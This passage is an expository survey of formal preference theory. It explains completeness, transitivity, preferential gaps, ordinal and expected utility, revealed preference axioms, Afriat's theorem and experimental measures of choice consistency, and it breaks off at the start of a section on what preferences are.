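# Completeness, comparability and revealed preference in formal preference theory

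## Preference orders and utility numbers

A preference is an agent's comparative evaluation of two options, as when Ann prefers tea to coffee, or a family prefers a small house near the school to a big one further out. Formal preference theory, a field shared by economists and philosophers, studies how such comparisons fit together. The standard model assumes that the agent can rank every pair of options and that these rankings form a single order from best to worst, possibly with ties. Given those assumptions, and one more when the set of options is very large, each option can be assigned a number so that preferred options get higher numbers and tied options get equal ones. Economists and decision theorists call this assignment a "utility function".

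"Preference" has a narrower meaning in formal theory than in everyday speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines preferences as "subjective comparative evaluations". They belong to an agent, either an individual or a collective, and always compare one item with another. "Ann prefers tea to coffee" therefore describes Ann's evaluation, and it leaves open whether tea is better than coffee and whether Ann thinks either is any good. *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein 2023) treats preferences as a mental attitude that exists apart from any choice. It gives the examples of a person's preferences about the weather and about what she would have done had she lived 3,000 years ago. Some economists have tried to define preference by choice instead, but neither example makes much sense under that definition.

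Different disciplines compare different kinds of options. Economists usually compare bundles of goods, written as lists of quantities, so that three apples and two pears become (3, 2). But people mostly care about what they can do with goods. Whether someone prefers a load of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to keep warm or build a shelter. Most philosophers compare propositions, which can describe the result as well as the goods, but propositions can overlap. If someone says "I prefer having a dog to having a cat", we still don't know what she thinks of having both. Formal work mostly avoids this problem by requiring that the options exclude one another (a dog and no cat, a cat and no dog). Options can also be outcomes, which are the final results of actions, or lotteries, which assign a probability to each of several outcomes. Lotteries are important below because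 they give utility numbers more meaning than a ranking has.

### The basic relations

The theory needs only one primitive relation, weak preference, written X ≽ Y, which means that X is at least as preferred as Y. Rubinstein (2012), in *Lecture Notes in Microeconomic Theory*, introduces it through an imaginary questionnaire with the yes-or-no question "Is X at least as preferred as Y?" for every ordered pair. Two different options give two such questions, and so four possible pairs of answers.

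| X ≽ Y? | Y ≽ X? | The agent's attitude | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Strict preference for X | X ≻ Y |
| No | Yes | Strict preference for Y | Y ≻ X |
| Yes | Yes | Indifference | X ~ Y |
| No | No | Preferential gap | X ∥ Y |

Completeness requires every pair to get at least one Yes, which rules out the last row. A parent who ranks holidays only where her two children agree violates it. If one child prefers the beach and the other prefers the mountains, she doesn't rank the two. Rubinstein acknowledges that completeness is a substantive assumption. In another version of his questionnaire, the respondent must tick "I prefer x", "I prefer y" or "I am indifferent", and he lists answers that this format excludes, including "They are incomparable" and "I have no opinion".

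A gap in a preference order need not be permanent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of gap: those that more reflection or information would close in exactly one way, those that could close in several ways, and those that nothing would close. Many gaps are also harmless. For example, someone who must pick one of five objects and knows she prefers the first to all the others does not need to rank the remaining four.

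Transitivity requires that if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. If tea is at least as preferred as coffee, and coffee as water, then tea is at least as preferred as water. Acyclicity is weaker because it forbids only a chain of strict preferences that leads back to its start, such as tea ≻ coffee ≻ water ≻ tea. An agent with tea ≻ coffee, coffee ≻ water and tea ~ water satisfies acyclicity but violates transitivity.

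Procedures that look sensible can violate both conditions. Suppose someone compares three flats by rent, size and location, and prefers whichever flat wins on two of them. Rent ranks the flats a, b, c; size ranks them b, c, a; location ranks them c, a, b. Then a beats b on rent and location, b beats c on rent and size, and c beats a on size and location, so the preferences form a cycle. A limited ability to tell options apart causes a milder violation. Rubinstein describes someone who prefers larger numbers but cannot tell two numbers apart unless they differ by at least 1. He is indifferent between 1.5 and 0.8, and between 0.8 and 0.3, yet he strictly prefers 1.5 to 0.3. His strict preferences never form a cycle, but his indifference is not transitive.

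Survey respondents often violate transitivity. Osborne and Rubinstein report about 1,300 responses to an online questionnaire whose 36 questions covered every pair from nine holiday packages. Only 15% of the responses contained no violation, and the median respondent answered inconsistently on 6 of the 84 possible sets of three packages. Two of the packages were the same weekend in Paris with the features listed in a different order. Almost everyone declared indifference between those two, yet a quarter of the participants ranked them inconsistently against a third package. Osborne and Rubinstein add that people who learn of their intransitivities tend to be embarrassed and to revise their answers. These results show how people answer a long and tiring questionnaire, and they are compatible with treating transitivity as a standard of rationality.

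### Telling a gap from indifference

An agent who strictly prefers neither X to Y nor Y to X may be indifferent between them or have a gap in its preferences. The two conditions look alike from the outside, because in both the agent may pick arbitrarily when forced to choose. They differ in how the agent responds when one option gets slightly better.

Most people have no strict preference between two pots that each hold ten one-dollar bills. If an eleventh bill is added to the first pot, they prefer that pot, and if a bill is removed from it instead, they prefer the second. An agent may also have no strict preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. But if a dollar is added to the egg, she may well still have no strict preference between the egg and the album, even though she strictly prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg without it. In that case she has a preferential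 gap between the egg and the album.

The test follows from transitivity. If X ~ Y and X+ is a sweetened version of X, so that X+ ≻ X, then X+ ≽ X and X ≽ Y, which gives X+ ≽ Y. If Y ≽ X+ also held, then X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X+ would give X ≽ X+, which contradicts X+ ≻ X. Hence X+ ≻ Y. An agent who is indifferent between X and Y must therefore strictly prefer X+ to Y, however small the sweetening, and by the same reasoning she must strictly prefer Y to any soured version of X. If even one sweetening leaves her without a strict preference, she was not indifferent.

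The philosopher Hare (2010) gives the full pattern in *Take the sugar*. He has no preference between A and B, prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, and still has no preference between A+ and B or between A and B+. He adds that the attitude can be turbulent, a "tortured ambivalence". People rarely feel that way about two identical sums of money. There is a separate dispute over whether people really have such gaps or only have trouble finding out what they prefer.

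The sweetening test is inconclusive if an extra dollar does tip the balance, because the agent may have been indifferent or may have had a gap so narrow that a dollar closed it. The test also presupposes transitivity. Rubinstein's undiscriminating individual is indifferent between 0 and 0.5, strictly prefers 1 to 0, and is indifferent between 1 and 0.5. His preferences are complete but not transitive, so the test wrongly indicates a gap between 0 and 0.5.

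### Ordinal utility

A utility function u represents a preference order when it assigns a number to each option in such a way that

X ≽ Y exactly when u(X) ≥ u(Y).

Osborne and Rubinstein give the order a ≻ b ~ c ≻ d, which can be represented by the numbers 5, −1, −1 and −17, or by 3, 2, 2 and 1. Any function that gives a the highest number, b and c the same number, and d the lowest also represents it. In general, if u represents an order and f is a strictly increasing function, then f(u) represents the order too, because f keeps larger numbers larger. Conversely, any two functions that represent the same order are increasing transformations of each other. A scale with these properties is called ordinal. We can't infer anything about the agent from the fact that the step from b down to d (16) is much bigger than the step from a down to b (6) in the first set of numbers, or from the fact that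 the two steps are equal in the second.

Of any two real numbers, one is at least as great as the other, so an order that has a utility function must be complete. It must also be transitive, because "at least as great as" is transitive for real numbers. A single utility function cannot represent a gap between the egg and the album, so theorists who allow gaps work with sets of utility functions.

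For most of the nineteenth century, economists took utility to be a quantity of pleasure that the agent tries to increase. Preference was derived from it: X is preferred to Y because X yields more pleasure. Irving Fisher in 1892 and Vilfredo Pareto in 1909 criticised this picture. Pareto argued that nobody could accurately measure pleasure, so social scientists should confine themselves to comparisons of more and less. That made preference the basic notion and utility a way of representing it with numbers. In 1934 John Hicks and Roy Allen went further and argued for removing cardinal utility (utility whose differences are meaningful) from economics altogether, to free the subject from psychological hedonism. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia describes it, people in their theory still act purposefully, and their preferences are still mental evaluations.

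The theory of what consumers buy lost little when utility numbers came to represent only the order of preferences. Suppose that Ann's preferences over apples and pears are represented by the number of apples multiplied by the number of pears. Two apples and six pears then score 12, as do three apples and four pears, so she is indifferent between giving up two pears for a third apple and keeping what she has. If every score is squared, both bundles score 144. The rate at which she will trade one good for the other depends only on the order of her preferences, so it stays the same under any relabelling of the numbers that preserves that order.

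### When a utility function exists

Completeness and transitivity are necessary for a utility function. Whether they are also sufficient depends on how many options there are.

Any complete and transitive preference order on a finite set can be represented by utility numbers, which can be assigned from the bottom up. The least preferred options, those to which every option is weakly preferred, get 1. Completeness and transitivity guarantee that there is at least one such option. If we go through the options one at a time, always keeping the less preferred of the two at hand, the last one kept is at the bottom. The least preferred of the remaining options get 2, and so on until none are left. Osborne and Rubinstein apply this to a cinema with 40 rows of 50 seats. Their filmgoer wants above all to sit far back and, within a row, as far to the left as possible. With rows numbered from the front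 and columns from the left, each seat gets 50 × row − column + 1, so the worst seat, at the right-hand end of the front row, gets 1 and the best gets 2,000.

Countable sets, whose members one can list in an infinite sequence, are nearly as easy. The first option on the list gets the number 0. Each later option gets the same number as any earlier one to which the agent is indifferent. If there is none, it gets a number above those of all the less preferred earlier options and below those of all the more preferred ones. Such a number always exists because there is another real number between any two. Whole numbers might not be enough. If an agent prefers every even positive integer to every odd one and, within each group, larger numbers to smaller ones, then 3, 5, 7 and so on all rank between 1 and 2, but infinitely many integers cannot fit between u(1) and u(2). Fractions work, for example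 u(n) = −1/n for odd n and u(n) = 1 − 1/n for even n.

On larger sets, a utility function may not exist. The standard example is a lexicographic order, which works like the order of words in a dictionary. An agent with this order over the points (x, y) in the plane prefers the point with the larger x, however small the difference, and compares y only to break ties. So (0.3, 0.1) ≻ (0.2, 0.9) ≻ (0.2, 0.8). The order is complete and transitive, but it has no utility function. Osborne and Rubinstein credit the proof to a footnote in a 1954 paper by the economist Gérard Debreu. It is enough to prove this for the square in which both coordinates run from 0 to 1, since a utility function for the whole plane would also work there.

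1. Suppose that some u represents the order. For every number a from 0 to 1, (a, 1) ≻ (a, 0), so u(a, 1) > u(a, 0). Between these two values lies at least one rational number (a fraction of whole numbers). Pick one and call it q(a).
2. Take any b greater than a. Then (b, 0) ≻ (a, 1), so u(b, 0) > u(a, 1). The whole interval that belongs to b lies above the whole interval that belongs to a, and therefore q(b) and q(a) are different.
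3. So each real number from 0 to 1 has a rational number of its own. But Georg Cantor proved that the rationals form a countable set and that the reals from 0 to 1 do not. There are too few rationals to go round, and u cannot exist.

The argument turns on there being uncountably many values of x, each of which needs its own stretch of the number line. The Stanford Encyclopedia is therefore wrong where it cites Debreu's example for the claim that a complete and transitive order can lack a utility function even on a finite set. The filmgoer's order is lexicographic too, and she has one. (A later passage in the same entry errs the other way, with the claim that all complete and transitive orders have utility functions.)

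The lexicographic order lacks continuity, the condition that if X ≻ Y, then options close enough to X are still strictly preferred to options close enough to Y. Here (1, 1) ≻ (1, 0), but (0.999, 1) is very close to (1, 1) and ranks below (1, 0). Debreu showed that a complete, transitive and continuous order over bundles of goods, the kind of space economists usually work with, has a continuous utility function. Chipman (1960), in *The Foundations of Utility*, showed that any complete and transitive order, even one without continuity, can be represented by using a list of numbers compared in dictionary fashion instead of a single number, whatever the options are. For the order on the plane, the list is (x, y).

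### Cardinal utility from lotteries

An ordinal scale does not show whether Ann's preference for tea over coffee is stronger than her preference for coffee over water. Comparing the two requires a scale on which differences between numbers are meaningful, as on a thermometer, where 43°C is as far above 41°C as 29°C is above 27°C. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, found a way to build such a scale from preferences alone, by including preferences between lotteries.

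Write pX + (1−p)Z for the lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, in a common modern form, has four axioms, which apply to all lotteries X, Y and Z:

- *Completeness*: X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
- *Transitivity*: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- *Independence*: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1−p)Z ≻ pY + (1−p)Z for every p strictly between 0 and 1. If Ann prefers tea to coffee, she also prefers a coin flip between tea and water to a coin flip between coffee and water.
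- *Continuity*: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then some mixture of X and Z is strictly preferred to Y, and Y is strictly preferred to some other mixture of X and Z (both with probabilities strictly between 0 and 1). This rules out an agent who would refuse any chance of Z, however tiny, for the sake of getting X instead of Y.

The expected utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of a function u over its outcomes. An agent's preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if there is a u such that the agent weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first lottery's expected utility is at least as high as the second's. This function is unique up to the choice of a zero and a unit.

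Suppose that A ≻ B ≻ C. The zero and the unit are free, so set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. Now offer the agent a choice between B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. When p is near 1 she takes the lottery, and when it is near 0 she takes B. Somewhere in between she is indifferent, and suppose this happens at 70%. Then

u(B) = 0.7 × u(A) + 0.3 × u(C) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

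From this one answer, we can work out some of her other preferences without asking her. Suppose she can have either a 50% chance of B or a 40% chance of A, with C otherwise in both cases. The first has expected utility 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 and the second 0.4, so she prefers the second. This calculation relies on the independence axiom, which, together with the other axioms, lets us replace B with the lottery she finds equally attractive. A 50% chance of B is then equivalent to a 35% chance of A, because half of 70% is 35%.

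Rescaling the utilities does not change the preferences they represent. If u(A) = 100 and u(C) = 20, then u(B) = 76, and the step from B to A is still three-sevenths of the step from C to B. Squaring the utilities does change the preferences they represent, although it is an increasing transformation on these numbers and would be acceptable on an ordinal scale. It turns 1, 0.7 and 0 into 1, 0.49 and 0. A gamble that gives A with 60% probability and C otherwise would then score 0.6 and rank above B, although the agent prefers B.

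The theorist constructs utility numbers such as the 0.7 to fit the agent's preferences, so they do not measure a quantity of pleasure, as utility was once supposed to. The theorem also does not show that anyone ought to satisfy the axioms. It assumes completeness, so it does not apply to an agent with even one preferential gap. An argument that rational agents have no gaps therefore needs another basis, such as the claim that gaps expose an agent to losing trades.

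Even for an agent who satisfies all four axioms, utility numbers don't separate how much she values an outcome from her attitude to risk. Someone who is indifferent between $40 for certain and an even chance of $100 or nothing has a utility for $40 exactly halfway between her utilities for $0 and $100. Her preferences over these lotteries are consistent with the first $40 mattering as much to her as the next $60, but also with her valuing every dollar equally and disliking risk itself. Ratios of utilities are meaningless because the zero is arbitrary. B is not "70% as good" as A, and on the second scale the ratio is 76%. We also can't use the numbers to compare how strongly two people care. If Ben, like Ann, is indifferent between B and a 70% chance of A, his u(B) is 0.7 too, but only because both scales were stipulated to run from 0 to 1. Ben may still care far more than Ann about which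 of the three he gets.

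## Recovering a preference order from choices

In Rubinstein's imaginary questionnaire, an agent reports what she prefers. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed looking instead at what people buy. He wanted to "start anew" without "the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Suppose a shopper buys one batch of goods when another would have cost her no more. An economist can record that she selected the first over the second without assuming anything about pleasure.

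Most economists use Samuelson's construction without adopting his definition of preference as choice. In this construction, X is revealed at least as good as Y if the agent chooses X from some menu that also contains Y. A menu is the set of options available in one choice. The agent's choices from different menus must be consistent with one another for the resulting relation to be an order that utility numbers can represent.

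### Choice functions and the Weak Axiom

For each menu, a choice function gives the options the agent is willing to choose. It gives at least one option and may give several, as when a diner would be happy with either the soup or the salad.

A choice function can be hard to observe. Border (2012), in *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice*, imagines going to the same cafeteria three days in a row and eating a burrito, then pasta, then sushi. An observer could treat all three dishes as acceptable choices from one menu, or treat the sequence as a single choice of a plan for the week. In a laboratory, one can ask people to cross out the options they reject and count the rest as chosen, but shop receipts don't show which options a buyer rejected.

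The economist Amartya Sen described two conditions on choice functions, known as properties α and β.

- *Property α*: if the agent chooses X from a menu, she also chooses X from any smaller menu that still contains it. Someone who picks tea from tea, coffee and water, but only coffee when the water runs out, violates α.
- *Property β*: if the agent chooses both X and Y from a menu, then from any larger menu that contains all the same options she chooses either both of them or neither. Suppose some friends would be equally happy with two of the restaurants within walking distance, and then find that they have a car. A restaurant further away may now beat both, but if one of the two is still acceptable, so is the other.

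The Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference combines the two conditions. If the agent chooses X from a menu that contains Y, then whenever she chooses Y from a menu that contains X, she must also choose X. So she can't choose X over Y from one menu and Y over X from another.

The Weak Axiom is equivalent to α and β together, provided that every pair is offered. To derive it from them, suppose the agent chooses X from a menu A that contains Y, and Y from a menu B that contains X. By α, she chooses both X and Y when they are the only options. Since she chooses Y from B, which contains both, β implies that she chooses X from B too. People sometimes have good reasons to violate these conditions. A polite guest may decline the last apple but take one from a full bowl, which raises the question of whether taking an apple is the same option in both cases.

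### The Arrow–Sen result

Kenneth Arrow in 1959 and Sen in 1971 connected the Weak Axiom to preference orders. Take an agent who chooses at least one option from every finite menu. Her choices satisfy the Weak Axiom if and only if there is a complete and transitive order such that, from each menu, she chooses exactly the options that rank at least as high as everything else on it. Border adds that menus of two and three options are enough for the proof.

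An agent who always chooses what is best by such an order clearly satisfies the axiom. The other direction takes three steps.

1. The revealed relation is complete. From the menu {X, Y} the agent chooses X, Y or both, so at least one is revealed at least as good as the other.
2. It is transitive. Suppose X is revealed at least as good as Y, and Y as Z. From {X, Y, Z} she must choose something. If she chooses Z, the Weak Axiom implies that she chooses Y too, and if she chooses Y, it implies that she chooses X too. In every case she chooses X with Z available, so X is revealed at least as good as Z.
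3. It explains her choices. Whatever she chooses from a menu is, by definition, revealed at least as good as everything else there. Conversely, suppose X is revealed at least as good as everything on the menu. She chooses something from it, say W, and since X is revealed at least as good as W, the Weak Axiom implies that she chooses X too.

Transitivity is neither necessary nor sufficient for a revealed preference relation to explain a person's choices. *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* (Schenone, 2023) shows this with two examples, inferring the relation only from choices between pairs. A shopper's choices between pairs of fruit rank apples first, bananas and kiwis equal second, and dates last. This order is transitive, but it doesn't explain why she is willing to choose dates as well as apples when offered all four. A traveller picks Amsterdam over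 Brussels, but would take either option when offered Korea and one of those cities. Offered all three, he would take Amsterdam or Korea. The relation explains his choices because he never chooses an option when a strictly better one is available. But it is not transitive, since Brussels is level with Korea, and Korea with Amsterdam, while Amsterdam is preferred to Brussels.

Step 1 of the proof does not use the Weak Axiom. The revealed relation is complete because the agent has to choose something from every pair. As Schenone notes, this holds whatever she chooses, so the construction doesn't test completeness. Border says that if he were offered a holiday in Cork or one in Ayr, he might have no feeling that relates the two, and that this differs from being indifferent. If he goes to Cork anyway, his choice reveals Cork to be at least as good as Ayr, because a choice function cannot represent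 the absence of a preference.

A preferential gap can still affect the results without being identified as a gap. Schenone's traveller might have a gap between Korea and each of the European cities, and be willing to take any option unless he prefers another on the menu. The construction would then represent his gaps as indifference and his preferences as intransitive.

The Weak Axiom also places no limits on what the agent likes. Border imagines someone so afraid of odd numbers that he prefers $2 to $1,001, and $1,001 to $1. He takes $1,001 when the alternative is $1, and $2 when all three amounts are on offer. His choices satisfy the axiom, though most people would call him irrational.

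### Purchases at given prices

Nobody observes an agent's choices from all pairs and triples. Economists who study consumers usually have a finite list of purchases, each made at known prices. The menu is then a budget, the set of all bundles the consumer can afford. Border quotes the economist Hal Varian, who says such data can be used to check whether purchases are consistent with preference maximization, recover the preferences, and forecast what the consumer will buy at other prices.

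When a consumer chooses within a budget, we can tell from prices which other bundles she could have bought. If she buys one bundle when another costs no more, the bundle she buys is revealed at least as good. If the other costs strictly less, the bundle she buys is strictly revealed preferred, because she could have bought the cheaper bundle and spent the change on a little more of something. This inference assumes that close to any bundle there is another she likes better. It can also fail when goods come only in whole units, since the change may not buy anything. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, point out that a utility maximizer can then violate the axioms below.

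Samuelson's version of the Weak Axiom for budgets forbids a direct reversal. If the consumer buys one bundle when a different one costs no more, she must never buy that other bundle when the original costs no more. But preferences can form a cycle without any two purchases contradicting each other. Suppose a shopper buys one box a week, at these prices:

| Week | Tea | Coffee | Cocoa | She buys |
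|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $1 | $3 | Tea |
| 2 | $3 | $2 | $1 | Coffee |
| 3 | $1 | $3 | $2 | Cocoa |

Suppose a shopper buys tea in a week when coffee is cheaper, coffee in a week when cocoa is cheaper, and cocoa in a week when tea is cheaper. Each week, the third drink is too expensive for her. No two of her choices conflict, so the Weak Axiom holds. But together they imply that she prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, which is impossible in a transitive order.

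Hendrik Houthakker's Strong Axiom, from 1950, closes this loophole by forbidding chains of revealed preferences, of any length, that go through different bundles and return to the start. That is slightly too strict for a consumer who is indifferent between some bundles. Suppose apples and pears both cost $1, and someone with $2 buys two apples one day and two pears the next. Each bundle is revealed at least as good as the other, so she violates the Strong Axiom, but she may not care which fruit she gets. Varian's Generalized Axiom (GARP) forbids such a chain only if at least one link is strict. The tea drinker still violates it, but the fruit buyer satisfies it because her two bundles cost the same.

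### Afriat's theorem

Any consumer who maximizes a utility function that increases with the quantity of each good will satisfy GARP. If she violated it, utility would have to never rise along the chain, fall at least once, and still end where it began, which is impossible. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved the converse, that any finite set of purchases satisfying GARP could have come from maximizing such a function.

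Number the purchases, and write xₜ for the bundle that the consumer bought on occasion t and pₜ for the prices she faced. The cost of a bundle x at those prices is pₜ·x, the sum of price times quantity over all goods. In the form that Dziewulski and colleagues give, the theorem states that the following are equivalent:

- A complete and transitive preference order explains the purchases, and it is locally non-satiated, which means that near every bundle there is another that the consumer strictly prefers.
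- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- There are numbers uₜ, and positive numbers λₜ, such that for every pair of occasions s and t,

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ).

- A continuous, strictly increasing and concave utility function explains the purchases. (Concavity means roughly that further units add less and less.)

The theory assumes non-satiation because, without it, no set of purchases could contradict the theory. A consumer who is indifferent between all bundles might buy anything, so a constant utility function would fit every possible set of purchases.

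The inequalities turn the test into a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) relays Varian's interpretation of the numbers, in which uₜ is the consumer's utility on occasion t and λₜ is how much an extra dollar was worth to her then. The inequality limits the utility of any other bundle she bought. If xₛ would have cost $2 more than she spent on occasion t, its utility can exceed uₜ by at most 2λₜ.

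Suppose a shopper buys 3 apples and 1 pear at prices (1, 2), and 1 apple and 3 pears at prices (2, 1). She spends 5 each time, and each time the other bundle would have cost 7. Neither bundle is revealed preferred to the other, so GARP holds trivially. Setting u₁ = u₂ = 5 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 satisfies the inequalities, because 5 ≤ 5 + (7 − 5). Afriat's construction gives each bundle the lowest of the ceilings that the purchases put on it. Here, for a apples and b pears, that is

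U(a, b) = the smaller of a + 2b and 2a + b.

A bundle's utility U is its cost at whichever day's prices make it cheaper. Both purchases have utility 5. Any bundle the shopper could have afforded on either day costs at most 5 at that day's prices, so its utility is at most 5. She therefore maximized U both times.

The shopper may well not have this utility function, though. If we set u₂ = 6 instead, the inequalities still hold, and the construction gives the smaller of a + 2b and 2a + b + 1, which gives 1 apple and 3 pears a score of 6 and ranks them above 3 apples and 1 pear. If we set u₁ = 6 and u₂ = 5, the ranking is reversed. *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) explains that whenever the purchases do not reveal one bundle to be at least as good as another, directly or through a chain, some order that fits the data ranks the second bundle above the first. The theorem shows that some complete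 order fits the data, and we can rely on the rankings that all such orders share. It doesn't show that the shopper has any attitude to the pairs they rank differently, and she may have a preferential gap there.

A consumer's purchases likewise don't show that her utility function is concave. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019) notes that maximizing a concave utility function has the same empirical content as maximizing any locally non-satiated one, so no finite set of purchases could be evidence against concavity in particular. More data would not always settle such questions. Border points out that a consumer who cares only about apples and one with a lexicographic order, who uses pears only to break ties, both spend all their money on apples at any prices. Their purchases are identical, although a utility function can represent only the first consumer's preferences.

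### Measuring inconsistency

Suppose another shopper buys (1, 2), meaning 1 apple and 2 pears, when the prices are (1, 2), and buys (2, 1) when the prices are (2, 1).

| Prices | She buys | What she pays | What the other bundle would have cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (1, 2) | 1 + 4 = 5 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 4 + 1 = 5 | 2 + 2 = 4 |

Each bundle is strictly revealed preferred to the other, so she violates the Weak, Strong and Generalized Axioms. The inequalities also fail, because they require u₂ ≤ u₁ − λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − λ₂. Adding these gives 0 ≤ −λ₁ − λ₂, which is impossible if both λs are positive.

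Her preferences could still be transitive. Suppose she prefers one bundle to another only when it has more of one fruit and no less of the other, and has a gap between all other pairs. This order is transitive. If a bundle uses up her whole budget, she can't afford anything she prefers to it, so she might buy any such bundle, including the two in the table. GARP jointly tests completeness, transitivity, non-satiation, and the assumption that preferences stay the same from one purchase to the next.

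GARP gives only a pass or a fail, and one violation in a long list of purchases is enough to fail. In the early 1970s Afriat proposed a measure of how far the purchases are from passing, the critical cost efficiency index. His method multiplies every budget by a number e between 0 and 1, and counts a chosen bundle as revealed preferred to another only if the other would have fitted within the reduced budget. Lowering e removes comparisons, and the index is the largest e at which no violations remain.

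In the example, the reduced budget is 5e and the rejected bundle costs 4 on both occasions. When e is above 0.8, the rejected bundle still costs less than the reduced budget, so the violation remains. When e is 0.8, the two amounts are equal, so neither comparison is strict and GARP holds, which makes the index 0.8.

One common reading is that the shopper wasted a fifth of her money, because she paid 5 for (1, 2) when she could have had (2, 1) for 4, and her other purchase seems to show that she likes (2, 1) better. Echenique (2021), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, disputes this reading and shows that an agent whose preferences are less stable than another's can get a higher score. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, defend a version of it in which the index measures how far an agent overspends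 to reach her utility targets. This gives the index a definite meaning but assumes that she has such targets and reaches them inefficiently. It doesn't address Echenique's point about unstable preferences.

An index of 1 doesn't quite guarantee consistency either. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that GARP can still fail if one of the comparisons holds with equality. For example, a shopper buys (1, 3) for 4 at prices (1, 1), when (3, 1) would have cost the same. Later she buys (3, 1) for 7 at prices (2, 1), when (1, 3) would have cost 5. These choices violate GARP, but any cut to her budgets, however small, makes (3, 1) unaffordable on the first occasion and removes the violation.

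### When a test has little power

We learn little from a consumer passing GARP if she could hardly have failed. Suppose prices stay at (1, 2) while a shopper's income doubles from 5 to 10, and she spends all of it each time. Her later purchase costs 10, so she could not have afforded it before. It may be revealed preferred to her earlier purchase, but the reverse cannot happen, so a violation is impossible. Small price changes don't make the test much more demanding. If the first price rises by a tenth and her income rises from 5 to 8, she can still afford everything she could afford before. Data on households whose incomes grow while relative prices barely move are therefore easy to fit with a utility function.

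Two purchases can contradict each other only if the budget lines cross and the consumer chooses from particular stretches of both. In the example with an index of 0.8, the lines cross where she buys 5/3 of each fruit. The purchases conflict only if she buys fewer than 5/3 apples at prices (1, 2) and fewer than 5/3 pears at prices (2, 1). Each of these stretches is a third of its line. A shopper who picked a point on each line at random would land on both stretches one time in nine, so she would pass the test 89% of the time without having any preferences.

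The remedy is to use many budgets that cross at varied angles. Twenty-five budgets give 300 pairs to compare, as well as longer chains. In an experiment the researcher can choose the budgets, which is a large advantage over shop data.

### How consistent people are

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2013) reports such an experiment with 1,182 adults from an online panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 decisions, a computer drew a budget line at random, and the participant chose an allocation of points between two accounts from that line. Each participant was paid for one randomly selected decision, at €0.25 for each point in one of the two accounts, which were equally likely to be picked. The accounts serve as the two goods, and the slope of the line sets their relative price. The researchers considered 25 decisions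 over such a wide range of budgets enough for a powerful test.

The average efficiency index was 0.881, which means that budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove the violations. Scores varied a lot among participants. The average was 5.1 percentage points lower for older participants than for younger ones, 3.3 points lower for people with low incomes than for those with high incomes, 2.6 points lower for less educated participants than for more educated ones, and 2.4 points lower for women than for men.

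In an earlier laboratory experiment, Choi and a partly different group of researchers tested 93 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley. The participants averaged 0.954, and 60 of them scored above 0.95. They faced 50 budgets rather than 25, which is a harder test because extra decisions can only add violations. The Dutch participants' lower scores are therefore not due to a stricter test. They could reflect the broader sample or the less controlled conditions of an online survey, but this comparison can't separate the two effects.

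Choi and colleagues also found that more consistent people tended to be richer. Among 517 households, those whose financial decision-maker scored one standard deviation higher on consistency had about 18% more wealth, after adjusting for income, education and other characteristics. Also adjusting for household income in two earlier years made little difference. The researchers conclude that the score reflects a general ability to make good decisions. That would explain the pattern, but the study didn't vary anyone's ability, so an unmeasured factor could drive both wealth and consistency.

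A poor strategy can also produce a high score. Someone who always puts every point into the same account is perfectly consistent, because she maximizes the number of points in it. But that account is often the more expensive one, and the other would have given her more points at the same odds. Only 29 participants used this strategy almost every time. To catch milder cases, the researchers mirrored every decision, swapping the prices and the accounts, and added the results to each person's data. Since both accounts are equally likely to pay out, a sensible participant should remain consistent in the combined data. The average index fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

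The shopper with an index of 0.8 shows how this works, since her two purchases are mirror images. If the fruits were accounts, a participant who chose (1, 2) at prices (1, 2) would have paid 5 for an even chance of 1 or 2 points, when she could have bought the same gamble for 4 by choosing (2, 1). In that case, it is hard to deny that she wasted a fifth of her budget.

Choi and colleagues mention several possible causes of violations, including slips of the hand, errors in arithmetic, rules of thumb that people adopt because the problem is hard, and influences on preference that change during the experiment, such as a shifting reference point. They add that a rule of thumb can also make someone look consistent, in which case the order her choices reveal may not be her actual preference order.

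## Whether a preference is behaviour, a state of mind or a pattern

In their warning, Choi and colleagues assume that a person has an actual preference order, distinct from her choices. Some economists deny this. They take "Ann prefers tea to coffee" to mean only that Ann chooses tea, or would choose it, when she can have either. Other theorists think the sentence describes something in Ann's mind that helps cause her to choose tea. Still others think it describes a pattern in how Ann responds to her circumstances, whatever produces the pattern. All three groups can use the same formal theory, but they disagree about whether a preference can explain a choice and whether completeness is a claim about Ann at all.

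### Preference as a summary of choice

*The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck 2024) distinguishes several things that people call "revealed preference theory". One is the research programme that runs from Samuelson to Afriat. Another is the view that choices are the only evidence economists should use. A third, which Beck calls behaviourism, is the view that preferences are nothing more than patterns in choice. An economist can accept the view about evidence and reject behaviourism, because preferences could be states of mind even if the only evidence of them were choices, such as the purchases listed on shop receipts.

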